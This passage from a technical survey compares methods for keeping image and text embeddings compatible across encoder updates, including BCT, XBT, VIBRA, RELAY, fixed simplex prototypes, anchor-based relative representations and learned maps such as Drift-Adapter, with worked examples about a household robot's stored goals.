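Zhou and colleagues also tested three successive updates across four generations of image network, from AlexNet to VGG to ResNet to ViT. Ordinary BCT failed at the second update. The ResNet version scored 48.9 on the VGG version's gallery, while the VGG version itself had scored 58.4. With BT², the corresponding scores were 61.5 and 61.0. But each update adds 32 numbers to the embedding, so one that starts with 128 has 224 after three updates. Zhou and colleagues expect that operators will eventually have to backfill to reset the size, and present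 the method as a way to delay this.

### Updating models that embed both images and text

BCT needs class labels, but many current encoders learn without them and so have no old classifier to freeze. Their original training data is also often unavailable. CLIP, a widely used example, trains an image encoder and a text encoder on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to place each picture near its caption, so that users can search images with text or the reverse. A new text encoder may therefore have to work with stored embeddings from the old image encoder.

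*Towards Cross-modal Backward-compatible Representation Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Jang and Lim, 2024) presents a method called XBT. It first trains a small network, the projection, to turn the new model's embedding of a text into the old model's embedding of the same text. This stage uses 67 million texts and no images. Jang and Lim assume that each model arranges images in its embedding space much as it arranges their captions, and therefore that the same projection will also work for images. Adding random noise to the text embeddings during training makes the projection less specific to text.

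The second stage uses 4 million captioned images and doesn't run the old model. It passes the new model's image and text embeddings through the projection and trains each projected image embedding to match its caption's. Training changes only small add-ons (LoRA matrices and, for images, some extra learned inputs) and a few parameters of the projection. The new model's own weights stay fixed, so removing the add-ons returns it to its original state.

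Jang and Lim upgraded a small CLIP model to a larger one and tested both on nocaps, a set of 4,500 images with ten captions each. They measured how often the top result was correct.

| Query encoder | Gallery encoder | Text query, image gallery | Image query, text gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 45.14 | 71.38 |
| New, unmodified | New, unmodified | 47.77 | 73.29 |
| New, best direct fine-tuning | Old | 43.48 | 69.78 |
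| New, XBT | Old | 48.02 | 75.02 |
| New, XBT | New, XBT | 63.48 | 77.22 |

Direct fine-tuning trained the new encoders against the old embeddings without the text-only stage, and all three versions scored below the baseline. XBT exceeded the baseline and even beat the unmodified new model on a fully backfilled gallery. Compatibility alone can't explain that result. The 4 million captioned images evidently made the new model better at this task, as its score of 63.48 on its own gallery confirms. Measured against that score, XBT delivered at most 16% of the available improvement for text queries and up to 62% for image queries.

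In Wang and colleagues' tests, XBT passed on both upgrades within Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, but failed on the switch from CLIP to Qwen, scoring 48.47 against a baseline of 50.09.

### Aiming for the right answer instead of the old one

Yang, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *VIBRA*, argue that methods like these have the wrong target. A new encoder that perfectly reproduces the old encoder's query vectors will return the same results, including the wrong ones, so it can do better only if its imitation is imperfect. This happened in their own tests, where Drift-Adapter's simple learned maps raised one score from 40.7 to 50.6, but the training does not aim for such gains.

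VIBRA learns a linear map from the new model's embeddings to the old space, so that new queries find relevant items in the old gallery. It fits the map so that each training image retrieves its own caption from among captions embedded by the old model. Other captions may fit the image too, so half of the loss rewards agreement with the new model's ranking of the same captions. VIBRA then averages the map's output with that of the best-fitting rotation, to limit distortion.

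For each training image, VIBRA then takes a weighted average of three query vectors in the old space: one from the new model, one from the old model and one from a third model used only during training. Because dot products are linear, searching with this average vector gives the same ranking as taking the same weighted average of the three sets of scores.

Averaging the models' scores can correct mistakes when the models make different ones. Suppose two models both give the right caption a score of 0.6. The first gives 0.7 to wrong caption A and 0.3 to wrong caption B, and the second reverses those two scores. Each model alone chooses a wrong caption, but after averaging, the right caption scores 0.6 and each wrong one scores 0.5. If both models preferred caption A to the right one, no weighted average would rank the right one first. In Yang and colleagues' tests, averaging corrected 10–13%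 of the new model's errors when the three models did not all share the same strongest wrong answer.

Running three models for every search would be slow, so the last step trains LoRA matrices in the new image encoder to make the encoder produce the average vector by itself. Text queries skip this step and use a combination of two maps from the new text encoder.

Yang and colleagues tested five upgrades on five datasets, using both image and text queries, and VIBRA beat every other compatible method in all 50 cases. When they used SigLIP2, the largest new model, to search Flickr photographs and captions encoded with the old CLIP model, image queries scored 54.0, compared with 40.7 for the old system and 69.1 after a full backfill. Text queries scored 30.3, compared with 21.8 and 51.5. Across all the tests, VIBRA achieved 55% of the improvement possible with backfilling.

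The third model gives VIBRA an advantage over its competitors, but most of the gain over rotation alone came from changing the target. Averaged over the five upgrades, the score for image queries was 50.3 with the rotation alone, 55.7 after the step that trains for relevance, and 57.6 with everything included.

If the owner of a stored goal wants to keep the results the old encoder gave, that change is unwelcome, and the training target would have to be the old encoder's own vector.

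The way VIBRA trains its final encoder is more useful here, because it matches whole vectors. Let t be the target vector, q the vector that the encoder actually produces, and g any stored vector of length 1. If q is within a distance δ of t, then

|q·g − t·g| = |(q − t)·g| ≤ δ.

No score can change by more than δ for any stored vector, and the top result stays the same if it led by more than 2δ. The same inequality, with t as the old encoder's embedding of a state and g as an agent's goal, limits how much the state's similarity to the goal can change. This limit applies only to states where the new embedding is within δ of the old one, and a small average error on training images doesn't guarantee that elsewhere.

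### Training one encoder at a time

The methods described so far either leave the gallery unchanged or assume that the operator will update it later. RELAY, by Wang and colleagues, is designed for a gradual backfill. It relies on a search system being able to use different encoders for queries and stored items.

RELAY first trains a new query encoder, with a linear projection on its output, to find the right items among the old stored vectors. The operator can deploy it before re-encoding any stored items. RELAY then freezes this query encoder and trains a new encoder for the stored items to work with it. While the items are being re-encoded, one query vector can search both old and new vectors, although their scores may need adjusting to a common scale. Once all the items are re-encoded, an optional third stage removes the projection and trains the query encoder further against the new stored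 vectors, which stay fixed.

Wang and colleagues tested three upgrades by using text to search for images. Joint training, the usual approach, trains both encoders together without regard for compatibility.

| Upgrade | Old system | New queries, old gallery | After backfill and third stage | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B to Qwen 2B | 61.05 | 71.28 | 73.46 | 74.02 |
| CLIP to Qwen 2B | 50.09 | 59.74 | 72.18 | 73.15 |
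| Qwen 2B to Qwen 8B | 61.05 | 69.71 | 75.57 | 75.58 |

Compatibility lowered the final system's score by less than one point in every case, and training took 15–34% fewer GPU-hours than joint training. In the first upgrade, both versions start from the same 2-billion-parameter network, so the 10-point gain on the old gallery comes from further training rather than a better underlying model. That training used captioned images from COCO and Flickr30K, the same two collections used in the test, so gains on unfamiliar material could be smaller.

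RELAY did not always score highest at the start of an upgrade. On the old CLIP gallery, it scored 59.74, while a version of BT² adapted to text and images scored 61.27. RELAY's second stage needs the original items because it re-encodes them, so someone who has only the vectors can use just the first stage.

### Control over the new model's training

All these methods change how the new encoder learns, but they require different amounts of access.

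| Method | Training of the new model | Needed from the old system | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Full | Classifier; encoder for new classes | Labelled images |
| BT² | Full, plus a reference model | Encoder and classifier | Labelled images |
| Orthogonal layer | Full | Average embedding of each class | Labelled images, old and new |
| XBT | Small add-ons | Text encoder, in the first stage | 67 million texts, 4 million captioned images |
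| VIBRA | Small add-ons and maps | Encoders, during training | 100,000 images, 2.35 million captions |
| RELAY | Small add-ons | Old embeddings of the training images | Captioned images |

The first three methods suit a company that develops its own encoder and keeps its old training data. The others start from a finished model, so anyone who can download its weights can use these methods. VIBRA's training, for example, takes less than an hour on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. Fine-tuning an agent's encoder may have side effects, though, because the parts of the agent that predict outcomes or choose actions may depend on the same embeddings. With XBT's removable add-ons, the agent could use the modified encoder only for comparisons with stored goals and the original for everything else, but it would have to run the encoder twice.

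A customer who gets embeddings from a commercial service such as Google's can't use any of these methods. The provider trains the model and returns only vectors, so the customer can't add an influence loss or a LoRA matrix. Unless the provider makes its new version compatible, the customer can only work with the vectors the encoder produces.

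## Fixing the coordinates before any update

Engineers can keep the embeddings of different encoder versions compatible by choosing a position in the embedding space for each class before training the first version, then training every version towards those positions. In its pure form, this method requires nothing from the old model.

### Classes at the corners of a simplex

*CoReS* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier with fixed vectors, called prototypes, at the corners of a regular simplex. All corners of this shape are equally far apart, as in an equilateral triangle in two dimensions or a regular tetrahedron in three. A simplex with K corners spans K − 1 dimensions, so a classifier with K prototypes needs embeddings of K − 1 numbers. The cosine between any two prototypes is −1/(K − 1). Some corners stay free for classes added later.

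In two dimensions there are three corners. Suppose the kitchen gets (1, 0), the hallway gets (−0.5, 0.87), and (−0.5, −0.87) is left unused. When a later version also has to recognise gardens, they take the third corner and the other two classes stay where they were. An ordinary classifier with two classes would tend to push them 180 degrees apart, and adding a third class would then force at least one of them to move. Biondi and colleagues saw this kind of movement when they added a sixth handwritten digit to a two-dimensional encoder. The angles between the first five digits changed, even though training continued from the old weights.

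The reserved corner has to take part in training from the start. For an image of class y with embedding z, the loss is

−log [ exp(w_y·z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z) ],

where the sum runs over all K prototypes, including the reserved ones. If it covered only the kitchen and the hallway, the best unit-length embedding for a kitchen picture would be (0.87, −0.5). That is 30 degrees from the kitchen's corner, because the loss would reward distance from the hallway and nothing would keep the picture out of the empty region. Adding gardens later would push kitchens back towards their corner and away from their stored vectors. With the reserved corner in the sum, the two pushes balance and the best direction is exactly (1, 0).

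In a face-verification experiment, every pair of versions passed the compatibility test for up to four updates. After nine updates, 58% of pairs passed, compared with 9% for BCT. Average accuracy was almost the same for both methods. Even with fixed corners, compatibility still varied with each version's starting weights. In a nine-update experiment on small images, 51% of pairs passed when every version started from the same random weights, 45% when each started from different random weights, and 38% when each continued from its predecessor's weights.

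In these tests, the pass rate barely changed between 100 and 10,000 reserved corners, but each embedding gets longer as the number of corners grows. For a landmark collection with 81,313 classes, each image needed 81,312 numbers, and a gallery of over 760,000 images would have taken more than 200 gigabytes. Biondi and colleagues kept only the 512 largest numbers in each vector and set the rest to zero.

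### Why fixed positions help, on average

Encoders trained this way are the ones for which Biondi and colleagues proved, in June 2026, that both compatibility inequalities hold on average. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The network is expressive enough to put each image's embedding anywhere, so the analysis can treat embeddings as free variables and ignore the layers that produce them.
- Every version uses the same fixed prototypes.
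- Each class fills a cap on the unit sphere, centred on its prototype, and the cap shrinks after an update.
- Old and new embeddings vary independently of each other within their caps.

A short argument shows why these assumptions are enough. If two random vectors are independent, their expected dot product is the dot product of their averages. The average of many unit vectors scattered around a prototype points towards the prototype but has a length m below 1, and m rises as the class tightens. Comparing new embeddings with old ones therefore gives these expected cosines:

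| Pair | Old with old | New with old |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | m_old² | m_new · m_old |
| Different classes | −m_old² / (K − 1) | −m_new · m_old / (K − 1) |

If m rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in the triangle, the cosine within a class rises from 0.64 to 0.72 and the cosine between classes falls from −0.32 to −0.36, both as required. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between classes falls only from −0.00064 to −0.00072, so almost all the benefit comes from the higher cosine within a class.

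Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) presented this version of the argument in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* and worked it out exactly for a standard bell-shaped distribution on the sphere. The June proof uses random sampling to estimate the average distances because the integrals generally have no closed form.

An earlier version of the theorem, in *Stationary Representations* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2024), was weaker. It modelled each class as a solid ball and measured straight-line distance. The same-class inequality then holds on average but the different-class one fails, so the paper described fixed prototypes as an optimal approximation to compatibility. The different-class inequality fails because shrinking a ball leaves its centre in place but reduces scatter, and less scatter means a smaller average distance between two balls.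 The 2026 version uses caps on a sphere and cosine distance. Tightening a cap moves its average outwards from the sphere's interior, away from the averages of other classes, and both inequalities hold on average.

Individual pairs can still get worse. Suppose the old encoder gives two kitchen photographs the same embedding, 30 degrees from the kitchen prototype, and the new encoder moves one of them onto the prototype. The class has tightened, as the theorem assumes, but that photograph's new embedding is 30 degrees from the other's stored vector instead of zero. This may not harm search over many kitchen pictures, but an agent with one stored goal could be relying on that pair.

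Not every class has to become more concentrated, either. When Ricci and colleagues replaced a small image classifier with a larger one and tested both on unfamiliar pictures, the raw class scores became more concentrated for only seven of ten classes, although the probabilities computed from those scores became more concentrated for all ten.

### Bringing the previous model back

Fixed prototypes align the average position of each class but leave the arrangement of images within a class open. To preserve more of it, Biondi and colleagues add a term that does use the previous encoder:

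total loss = λ · cross-entropy + (1 − λ) · contrastive loss

For image i, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(ρ cos(old(xᵢ), new(xᵢ))) / Σ exp(ρ cos(old(xᵢ), new(xⱼ))) ],

where the sum runs over the other images j in the training batch and ρ controls how strongly differences in cosine count. It rewards the new encoder for placing each image closer to its own old embedding than other images are. They argue that this combination is equivalent to training with cross-entropy under the compatibility constraints, although the argument relies on approximating the contrastive loss by another quantity.

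They tested it on long sequences of updates in which each version learned a few new classes and had access to only a small store of old images. The table gives the share of version pairs that passed in a sequence of 31 versions. The second column shows results for an earlier simplex method that penalises squared distance from the previous embeddings.

| Test | Simplex, combined loss | Simplex, squared distance | Best without a simplex |
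|---|---|---|---|
| Small everyday images | 77% | 2% | 2% |
| Bird photographs | 60% | 55% | 14% |
| Two replacements by better-trained models | 65% | 21% | 1% |
| Two replacements by different architectures | 58% | 34% | not comparable |

In the last row, the other methods failed because one replacement produced vectors of a different length. The simplex encoders always output 1,023 numbers, whichever network they use.

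However, the fixed classifier wasn't sufficient in a test with 16 versions, although the paper's title suggests it would be. With cross-entropy alone, no pairs passed. With λ = 0.1, which gives the contrastive loss nine times the weight of the cross-entropy, 90% passed. With the contrastive loss alone, 96% passed, but accuracy was somewhat lower. The CoReS experiments retrained on all the old data at each update, which probably made it easier to keep old classes at their corners.

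The method can also lower accuracy when there are few updates. After a single update on the bird photographs, its average accuracy was 41.6, compared with 46.8 for ordinary fine-tuning with the same store of old images. Over 31 versions, it was more accurate than fine-tuning, at 42.0 compared with 38.5.

### Using the class list as the coordinates

A fixed simplex works only if everyone who trains a version agrees to use it. Ordinary classifiers often arrange their classes in nearly the same shape, but its orientation can differ between models, so their embeddings still don't match. In October 2026, Ricci and colleagues avoided this problem by storing the classifier's outputs instead of the encoder's usual embedding. The class list then fixes the orientation. If output 17 means "beagle" in two models, a picture that both confidently classify as a beagle gives a high value in position 17 in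 both.

The method uses two forms of output. The first is the list of class probabilities. With C classes, the method subtracts 1/C from each probability and scales the resulting vector to length 1. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.37, −0.13 and −0.23 after subtraction, and 0.81, −0.29 and −0.51 after scaling. Without the subtraction, the cosine between two different classes could not be negative, because probabilities are never negative. The second form is the raw scores from which the model computes the probabilities, also scaled to length 1.

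If the new model has extra classes, the system drops their outputs from the query, subtracts the average of the remaining outputs from each of them, and rescales the result. The system needs to know only how many classes the old model had, provided the new model keeps them in the same order. It doesn't need training data or the old model itself.

The method works on pretrained classifiers that anyone can download. Ricci and colleagues tested two sequences, one of five networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, from AlexNet to the much newer MaxViT, and one of three vision transformers. For encoders without a class list, such as CLIP and the self-supervised DINO family, they trained a linear classifier on top and left the encoder unchanged. Each cell below gives the share of version pairs that passed, then the average search accuracy over all pairs, including each version paired with itself.

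| Models | Test images | Usual embeddings | Probabilities | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to MaxViT | ImageNet | 0%, 21.6 | 100%, 74.3 | 70%, 60.7 |
| AlexNet to MaxViT | Places365 | 0%, 8.4 | 90%, 15.9 | 20%, 21.4 |
| Vision transformers | ImageNet | 0%, 38.6 | 100%, 78.9 | 67%, 71.8 |
| Vision transformers | Places365 | 0%, 15.1 | 100%, 18.3 | 33%, 25.7 |
| DINO family | ImageNet | 0%, 35.5 | 100%, 71.0 | 67%, 68.7 |
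| CLIP family | ImageNet | 0%, 30.7 | 100%, 60.1 | 33%, 52.1 |

These results are striking for models that nobody trained to be compatible, but they are much weaker on Places365, a collection of scenes whose categories differ from ImageNet's. On Places365, the probabilities pass more often but the raw scores give better search results, probably because probabilities discard more of the information that distinguishes two images when neither fits any class well.

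A method can also have a high pass rate but search poorly. When Ricci and colleagues trained five successive versions on growing parts of ImageNet, the probability method passed on every pair with an average accuracy of 35.2. AdvBCT, the adversarial variant of BCT, passed on none but averaged 43.9. The test compares each method with its own old version, so weak old embeddings make it easier to pass. An operator should compare accuracies as well as pass rates.

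With the 81,313 landmark classes, a full vector takes 318 kibibytes to store. Keeping only the 256 largest values reduced this to 2 kibibytes and left the search results almost unchanged.

Ricci and colleagues say that an operator must choose one of the two forms before first building the gallery. Galleries of ordinary embeddings may be an exception. The classifier that Ricci and colleagues add to CLIP and DINO takes only the embedding as input, so an operator who still has the old encoder could train such a classifier and apply it to stored vectors without needing the original images.

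### Describing an item by its similarity to anchors

Class lists suit classifiers. A more general option is to describe each item by how similar it is to a fixed set of reference inputs. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, call these inputs anchors. For an item x and anchors a₁ to aₙ, the relative representation is the list

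r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₙ)) ),

where e is the encoder. The operator keeps the anchor images or texts themselves, so each new encoder can embed them again. New and old descriptions are then comparable even if the underlying vectors are not.

The household robot's kitchen is at (1, 0), and the anchors are the hallway (0.6, 0.8), the garden (0, 1) and the garage (0, −1). The kitchen's description lists its cosines with these anchors, (0.6, 0, 0). The 90-degree rotation leaves all three numbers unchanged. If the new encoder instead triples the first coordinate, the kitchen moves to (3, 0) and the hallway to (1.8, 0.8), and their cosine rises from 0.6 to 0.91.

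| Anchor | Original | After rotation | After uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| Garden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Garage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot accepts a match only when every number is within 0.1 of the stored one, it will recognise the kitchen after the rotation but not after the stretch. Anchors remove the need to find the rotation, but they don't repair an update that changes angles. Adding the same vector to every embedding also changes the cosines. Moschella and colleagues assume that the usual normalisation inside networks keeps the embeddings centred. Subtracting the anchors' average from every vector before computing the cosines would remove that shift.

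They tested the method on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different data. From about 20,000 words that appear in both, they chose 300 at random as anchors. The original vectors for the same word had an average cosine of 0.01 across the two sets. The relative vectors had an average of 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. The wider neighbourhoods agreed less well, with an average overlap equivalent to sharing five or six of the ten nearest words. A correct closest match is enough to find an item again, but an agent that ranks many states by closeness to a goal also depends on the wider neighbourhood.

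The number and choice of anchors matter. With the hallway as the only anchor, the kitchen and a different scene at (−0.28, 0.96) are both described by the single number 0.6. In general, distinguishing every direction in a d-dimensional embedding space requires d anchors that point in independent directions.

An operator can also adopt anchors after building a gallery. Items whose originals still exist can serve as anchors for items whose originals are lost, because the gallery already holds the old vectors of both.

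### Goals with a position by design

Suppose the robot's goal is "be in a kitchen", and the kitchen class has its own corner of a fixed simplex. The robot can store that corner instead of the embedding of one photograph, and no update will move it. But somebody has to define the class and supply labelled examples of it to every version of the encoder. A reserved corner has no meaning until the encoder is trained to map a class to it, so reserving corners for future goals doesn't preserve a goal whose class nobody has defined.

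The corner also keeps its coordinates if the labels change. If the people labelling the next training set count an office kitchenette as a kitchen, the robot will accept one too, although its stored goal has not changed. Even if the labels stay the same, the tightening described by the theorem brings more kitchen views close to the corner, so a robot with a fixed distance threshold may still stop at the doorway.

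Many goals are more specific than any class. "The blue mug upside down on the second shelf" is at best a position within a class, and fixed prototypes don't determine where in the class it lies. Anchors can describe such a goal even if no one foresaw it when training the first encoder, provided they differ in the properties that define the goal. If every anchor shows an upright mug, turning the mug over may hardly change the description. A pair of anchors that differ only in the mug's orientation would make the change easier to detect, as long as the new encoder still represents orientation.

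If the goal's original photograph is still available, encoding it again is simpler than describing it through anchors. Anchors are most useful when the agent has only the goal's old vector but still has other inputs that the old encoder embedded. They can also give a detector coordinates that stay the same when the embedding space is rotated, which is the idea behind anchor-based safety probes.

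## Translating between encoders with a learned map

A learned map converts one encoder's vectors into another encoder's coordinates. It leaves both encoders unchanged, so even a customer who gets only vectors from a commercial service can use a map. A backward map converts each new query's vector into the old space, where the system compares it with the unchanged gallery of stored vectors. A forward map converts the gallery into the new space instead.

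To fit either kind of map, the operator normally needs a paired sample of items that both encoders have embedded. The gallery already holds the old vectors, so the operator only has to run the new encoder on a few thousand items whose originals still exist. Losing the old encoder, which Vejendla lists as an obstacle, matters only if those stored vectors or originals are missing too.

### Finding the best rotation

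Put the new embeddings of the sample in the columns of a matrix X and the old embeddings of the same items in the columns of Y. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖QX − Y‖², the sum of squared distances between the mapped vectors and the old ones. Multiplying this out gives

‖QX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QXYᵀ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes that trace as large as possible. The solution, which Maystre and colleagues credit to Schönemann (1966), uses the singular value decomposition YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal, and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. Substituting this gives

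tr(QXYᵀ) = tr(QVΣUᵀ) = tr((UᵀQV)Σ).

The matrix UᵀQV is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is largest when they all equal 1, which happens when Q = UVᵀ.

Suppose the household robot's paired sample contains only the kitchen and the hallway. Their new embeddings are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their old ones are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
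|---|---|---|
| YXᵀ | (−0.48, 1.36) | (−0.64, 0.48) |
| U | (0.894, −0.447) | (0.447, 0.894) |
| Σ | (1.6, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| V | (−0.447, −0.894) | (0.894, −0.447) |
| Q = UVᵀ | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Q turns every vector back by 90 degrees, so it also sends the garden's new embedding, (−1, 0), to its old position at (0, 1), although the garden wasn't in the sample.

The fit is rarely this good. Suppose the old encoder placed the kitchen and hallway 53 degrees apart, and the new one places them 90 degrees apart. No rotation can remove the 37-degree difference. The best rotation splits it, leaving each scene about 18 degrees from its old position.

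Maystre and colleagues prove an upper limit on this leftover error. If the two encoders' dot products differ by a root-mean-square amount δ, the best rotation leaves an average squared distance of at most √(2D)·δ between the mapped and old vectors, where D is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.39, which guarantees an average cosine of at least 0.80 for vectors of length 1. The error may be much smaller for real pairs of encoders, but small differences in dot products can add up when there are many dimensions.

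A square matrix Q also requires both encoders to output vectors with the same number of dimensions. If they don't, the operator can pad the shorter vectors with zeros, truncate the longer ones or fit a rectangular Q. No method can preserve every distance when reducing vectors from 768 dimensions to 384.

### Affine maps and small networks

An affine map applies a linear map and then adds a fixed vector. Unlike a rotation, it can undo uneven stretching. To save memory and reduce overfitting, Vejendla uses a low-rank version,

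g(x) = ABᵀx + t,

where A and B each have only r columns. With 768 dimensions and r = 64, the map has about 99,000 adjustable numbers instead of 590,000. But its outputs vary in only 64 directions, so it loses any distinction that the old encoder made in the others.

A small residual network adds a correction that depends on where x lies in the space:

g(x) = x + W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Here σ is a smooth non-linear function, and the network has 256 hidden units. Training minimises the average squared distance between g(new(x)) and old(x).

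A more flexible map can also give worse results. When Maystre and colleagues retrained a film recommender, the fitted rotation retrieved more of the correct similar films than the best-fitting linear map did, probably because the rotation preserved the new model's geometry.

### Drift-Adapter's results

Vejendla's Drift-Adapter uses these three kinds of map. Its main tests used databases of one million items and 20,000 pairs. The scores are percentages of the recall of a fully backfilled new system, with the new encoder's top ten results counted as the correct answers.

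| Upgrade and test data | No map | Rotation | Low-rank affine | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to MPNet, news articles | 65.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| MiniLM to MPNet, encyclopedia entries | 58.9 | 96.8 | 97.9 | 99.0 |
| MiniLM to MPNet, emotional messages | 72.3 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Small CLIP to large CLIP, web images | 63.5 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 97.8 |
| GloVe to MPNet, news articles | 21.3 | 58.7 | 63.2 | 71.5 |

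GloVe is a much older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and each article's embedding in this test was the average of its word vectors. The drop to 71.5% suggests that maps work less well between very different kinds of encoder.

The maps are quick to fit and use. Fitting a rotation took 10–15 seconds on an ordinary processor, and training the network took about a minute on one A100. Applying a map added less than 10 microseconds to each query. The network still scored over 97% on the news articles when trained on only 5,000 pairs.

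Vejendla also examined the news queries that lost correct results. Many of the missing results were articles that fell between two topics, such as business and sport. Other failures involved people or companies that rarely appeared in the paired sample. A map with an excellent average score could likewise fail on a stored goal that describes an unusual situation.

One map may also be too simple for a whole collection. In a synthetic test, half the categories changed by an affine map and the other half by a more complicated distortion. A single network reached 85% of the new system's recall, while two networks, one for each half, reached 94%.

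### The unexplained baseline

The scores without a map are much too high for independently trained encoders. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 0.10% and 0.04% for two such comparisons between unmapped image encoders. Ten items picked at random from a million would include almost none of the right ones, so a score of 65% needs an explanation.

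The vectors also differ in dimension. MiniLM outputs 384 dimensions and MPNet 768, while the two CLIP models output 512 and 768. A dot product between vectors of different dimensions is undefined unless one is padded, truncated or projected. Vejendla describes such a step only for GloVe, where the reported results used a random projection. Even there, a score of 21.3% is surprising, since a random projection wouldn't be expected to align GloVe's vectors with MPNet's coordinates.

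The scores with a map are also hard to explain. The map is trained to turn the new encoder's query vector into the old encoder's vector for the same text, so a perfect map would return exactly the old encoder's results. A score of 99% would then mean that MiniLM and MPNet agree on almost all of their top-ten results. Zhao and colleagues tested five upgrades from MiniLM on web passages and found that 19% to 29% of the new encoder's top-ten passages were missing even from MiniLM's top fifty. An imperfect map can agree with the new encoder more often than the old encoder does, because the mapped query keeps some of the new encoder's structure, but reaching 99% this way would be remarkable.

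Another problem with the news test is that its million-item database was sampled from the standard AG-News training set, which has only 120,000 articles, so it must contain many repeats. An operator shouldn't expect 95–99% without repeating the test on their own data, though these problems don't prove that the maps fail.

### Comparing maps with the old system

Zhao and colleagues tested sixteen pairs of encoders, including a control that paired an encoder with itself, on a million web passages and a collection of Python functions. For each of the other fifteen pairs, they fitted rotations, full affine maps, low-rank maps of rank 64 and 128, and residual networks. They searched the web passages with real queries and counted a passage as correct if a human judge had marked it relevant.

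The poor results for MiniLM to bge-base were typical. In the table, the first three numeric columns are percentages of the new model's recall, and the last column is the best map's recall minus the old system's.

| Upgrade | Needed to match old system | Rotation | Best of five families | Difference from old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to bge-base | 94.7 | 47 | 64 | −0.272 |
| MiniLM to e5-base | 94.8 | 6 | 64 | −0.270 |
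| bge-small to bge-base | 98.3 | 78 | 78 | −0.180 |
| bge-base to Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 86 | 86 | −0.101 |
| CodeSage small to base (code) | 99.9 | 99 | 99 | −0.012 |
| Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 8B | 95.4 | 96 | 96 | +0.004 |

Only the upgrade between two sizes of Qwen3 did better than the old system. The gain was 11% of what a full backfill would give, small enough to count as a tie under the researchers' rule.

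More flexible maps didn't solve the problem. The residual networks started from the fitted affine maps, and their recall on the text pairs stayed within 0.025 of those maps' recall. Low-rank maps of rank 64 were the worst family on almost every pair, although they always beat rotations in Vejendla's tests.

On the web passages, search tended to be better when a rotation aligned the two sets of vectors more closely (a correlation of 0.755 over ten pairs). But all ten maps still did worse than the old system, so an operator could use this measure to estimate how badly a map would fail, without knowing what level of alignment is enough for success.

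A map also doesn't remove the need to re-encode the collection if the operator wants to retire the old index. Every document eventually needs a vector from the new encoder, so the map only postpones the work. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the definition of a complete migration and isn't an experimental result.

They prefer a method called window re-ranking, which also postpones the work but gives better results in the meantime. The old encoder and index pick, say, 50 candidates for a query. The new encoder then embeds any it hasn't yet processed and ranks all the candidates. In an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, this came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall after re-encoding 26% of the passages. The drawback is that encoding 50 documents delays the query by 31–187 milliseconds, or longer if other work is in the queue.

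The researchers planned eleven further migrations on Natural Questions, a collection of questions and Wikipedia passages, before running them. Their plan was to use window re-ranking for six, an ordinary rebuild for five and a map for none. The planned strategy was the best one in ten of the eleven cases.

Maps may still help to pick candidates. In the Qwen3 upgrade, choosing the window with mapped queries gave nearly the same quality as choosing it with the old encoder, and required slightly less re-encoding. If the original documents are gone, nobody can re-rank or rebuild with the new encoder, so the map may have to be permanent.

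### Why the results differ

One reason is that Vejendla measures agreement with the new encoder, while Zhao and colleagues use human judgements of relevance.

The queries differ too. In the Drift-Adapter text tests, the queries were the same kind of documents as those in the database and the paired sample. Web searches are usually short questions, and an encoder may place them in a different region from the passages that answer them. A map fitted to passages could therefore be inaccurate for questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also fitted maps on query pairs and reported the best result across their training sets.

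Their relevance labels mark only about one passage as relevant for most queries, so a search that finds a different good passage gets no credit. But the same labels apply to the old system, and missing labels are unlikely to explain a 0.27 loss in recall. The rotation code also seems to work, since it reached 98% of the new model's recall on the CodeSage pair.

The choice of encoders probably matters as well. MiniLM and MPNet both come from the SentenceTransformers library and may be more alike than MiniLM and bge-base. The size of the improvement matters too. When Ricci and colleagues replaced a small image network, ResNet-18, with a much better one, ViT-L, a rotation raised accuracy on the old gallery from 55.62 to 65.54. That was 86% of the new model's accuracy, and the old system had reached only 73%. The best map from bge-base to Qwen3 8B also reached 86% of the new model's performance,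 but this fell short of the old system, which had already reached 97%.

Maystre and colleagues also found that a stronger query encoder could greatly improve text search once a rotation had aligned it with the stored documents. Maps can therefore beat the old system, despite their failures on web passages, so an operator has to measure both.

### What a perfect backward map would do

If a backward map g were perfect, so that g(new(x)) = old(x) for every input x, the search results would stay the same, including the mistakes, and the update gain would be zero. The only benefit would be no longer having to run the old encoder.

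Someone preserving an objective may want a map that exactly recovers the old encoder's embeddings from the new one's, since it would keep every ranking, threshold and direction of improvement. But no such map exists if the new encoder has discarded something the old one used, such as whether a lamp is on.

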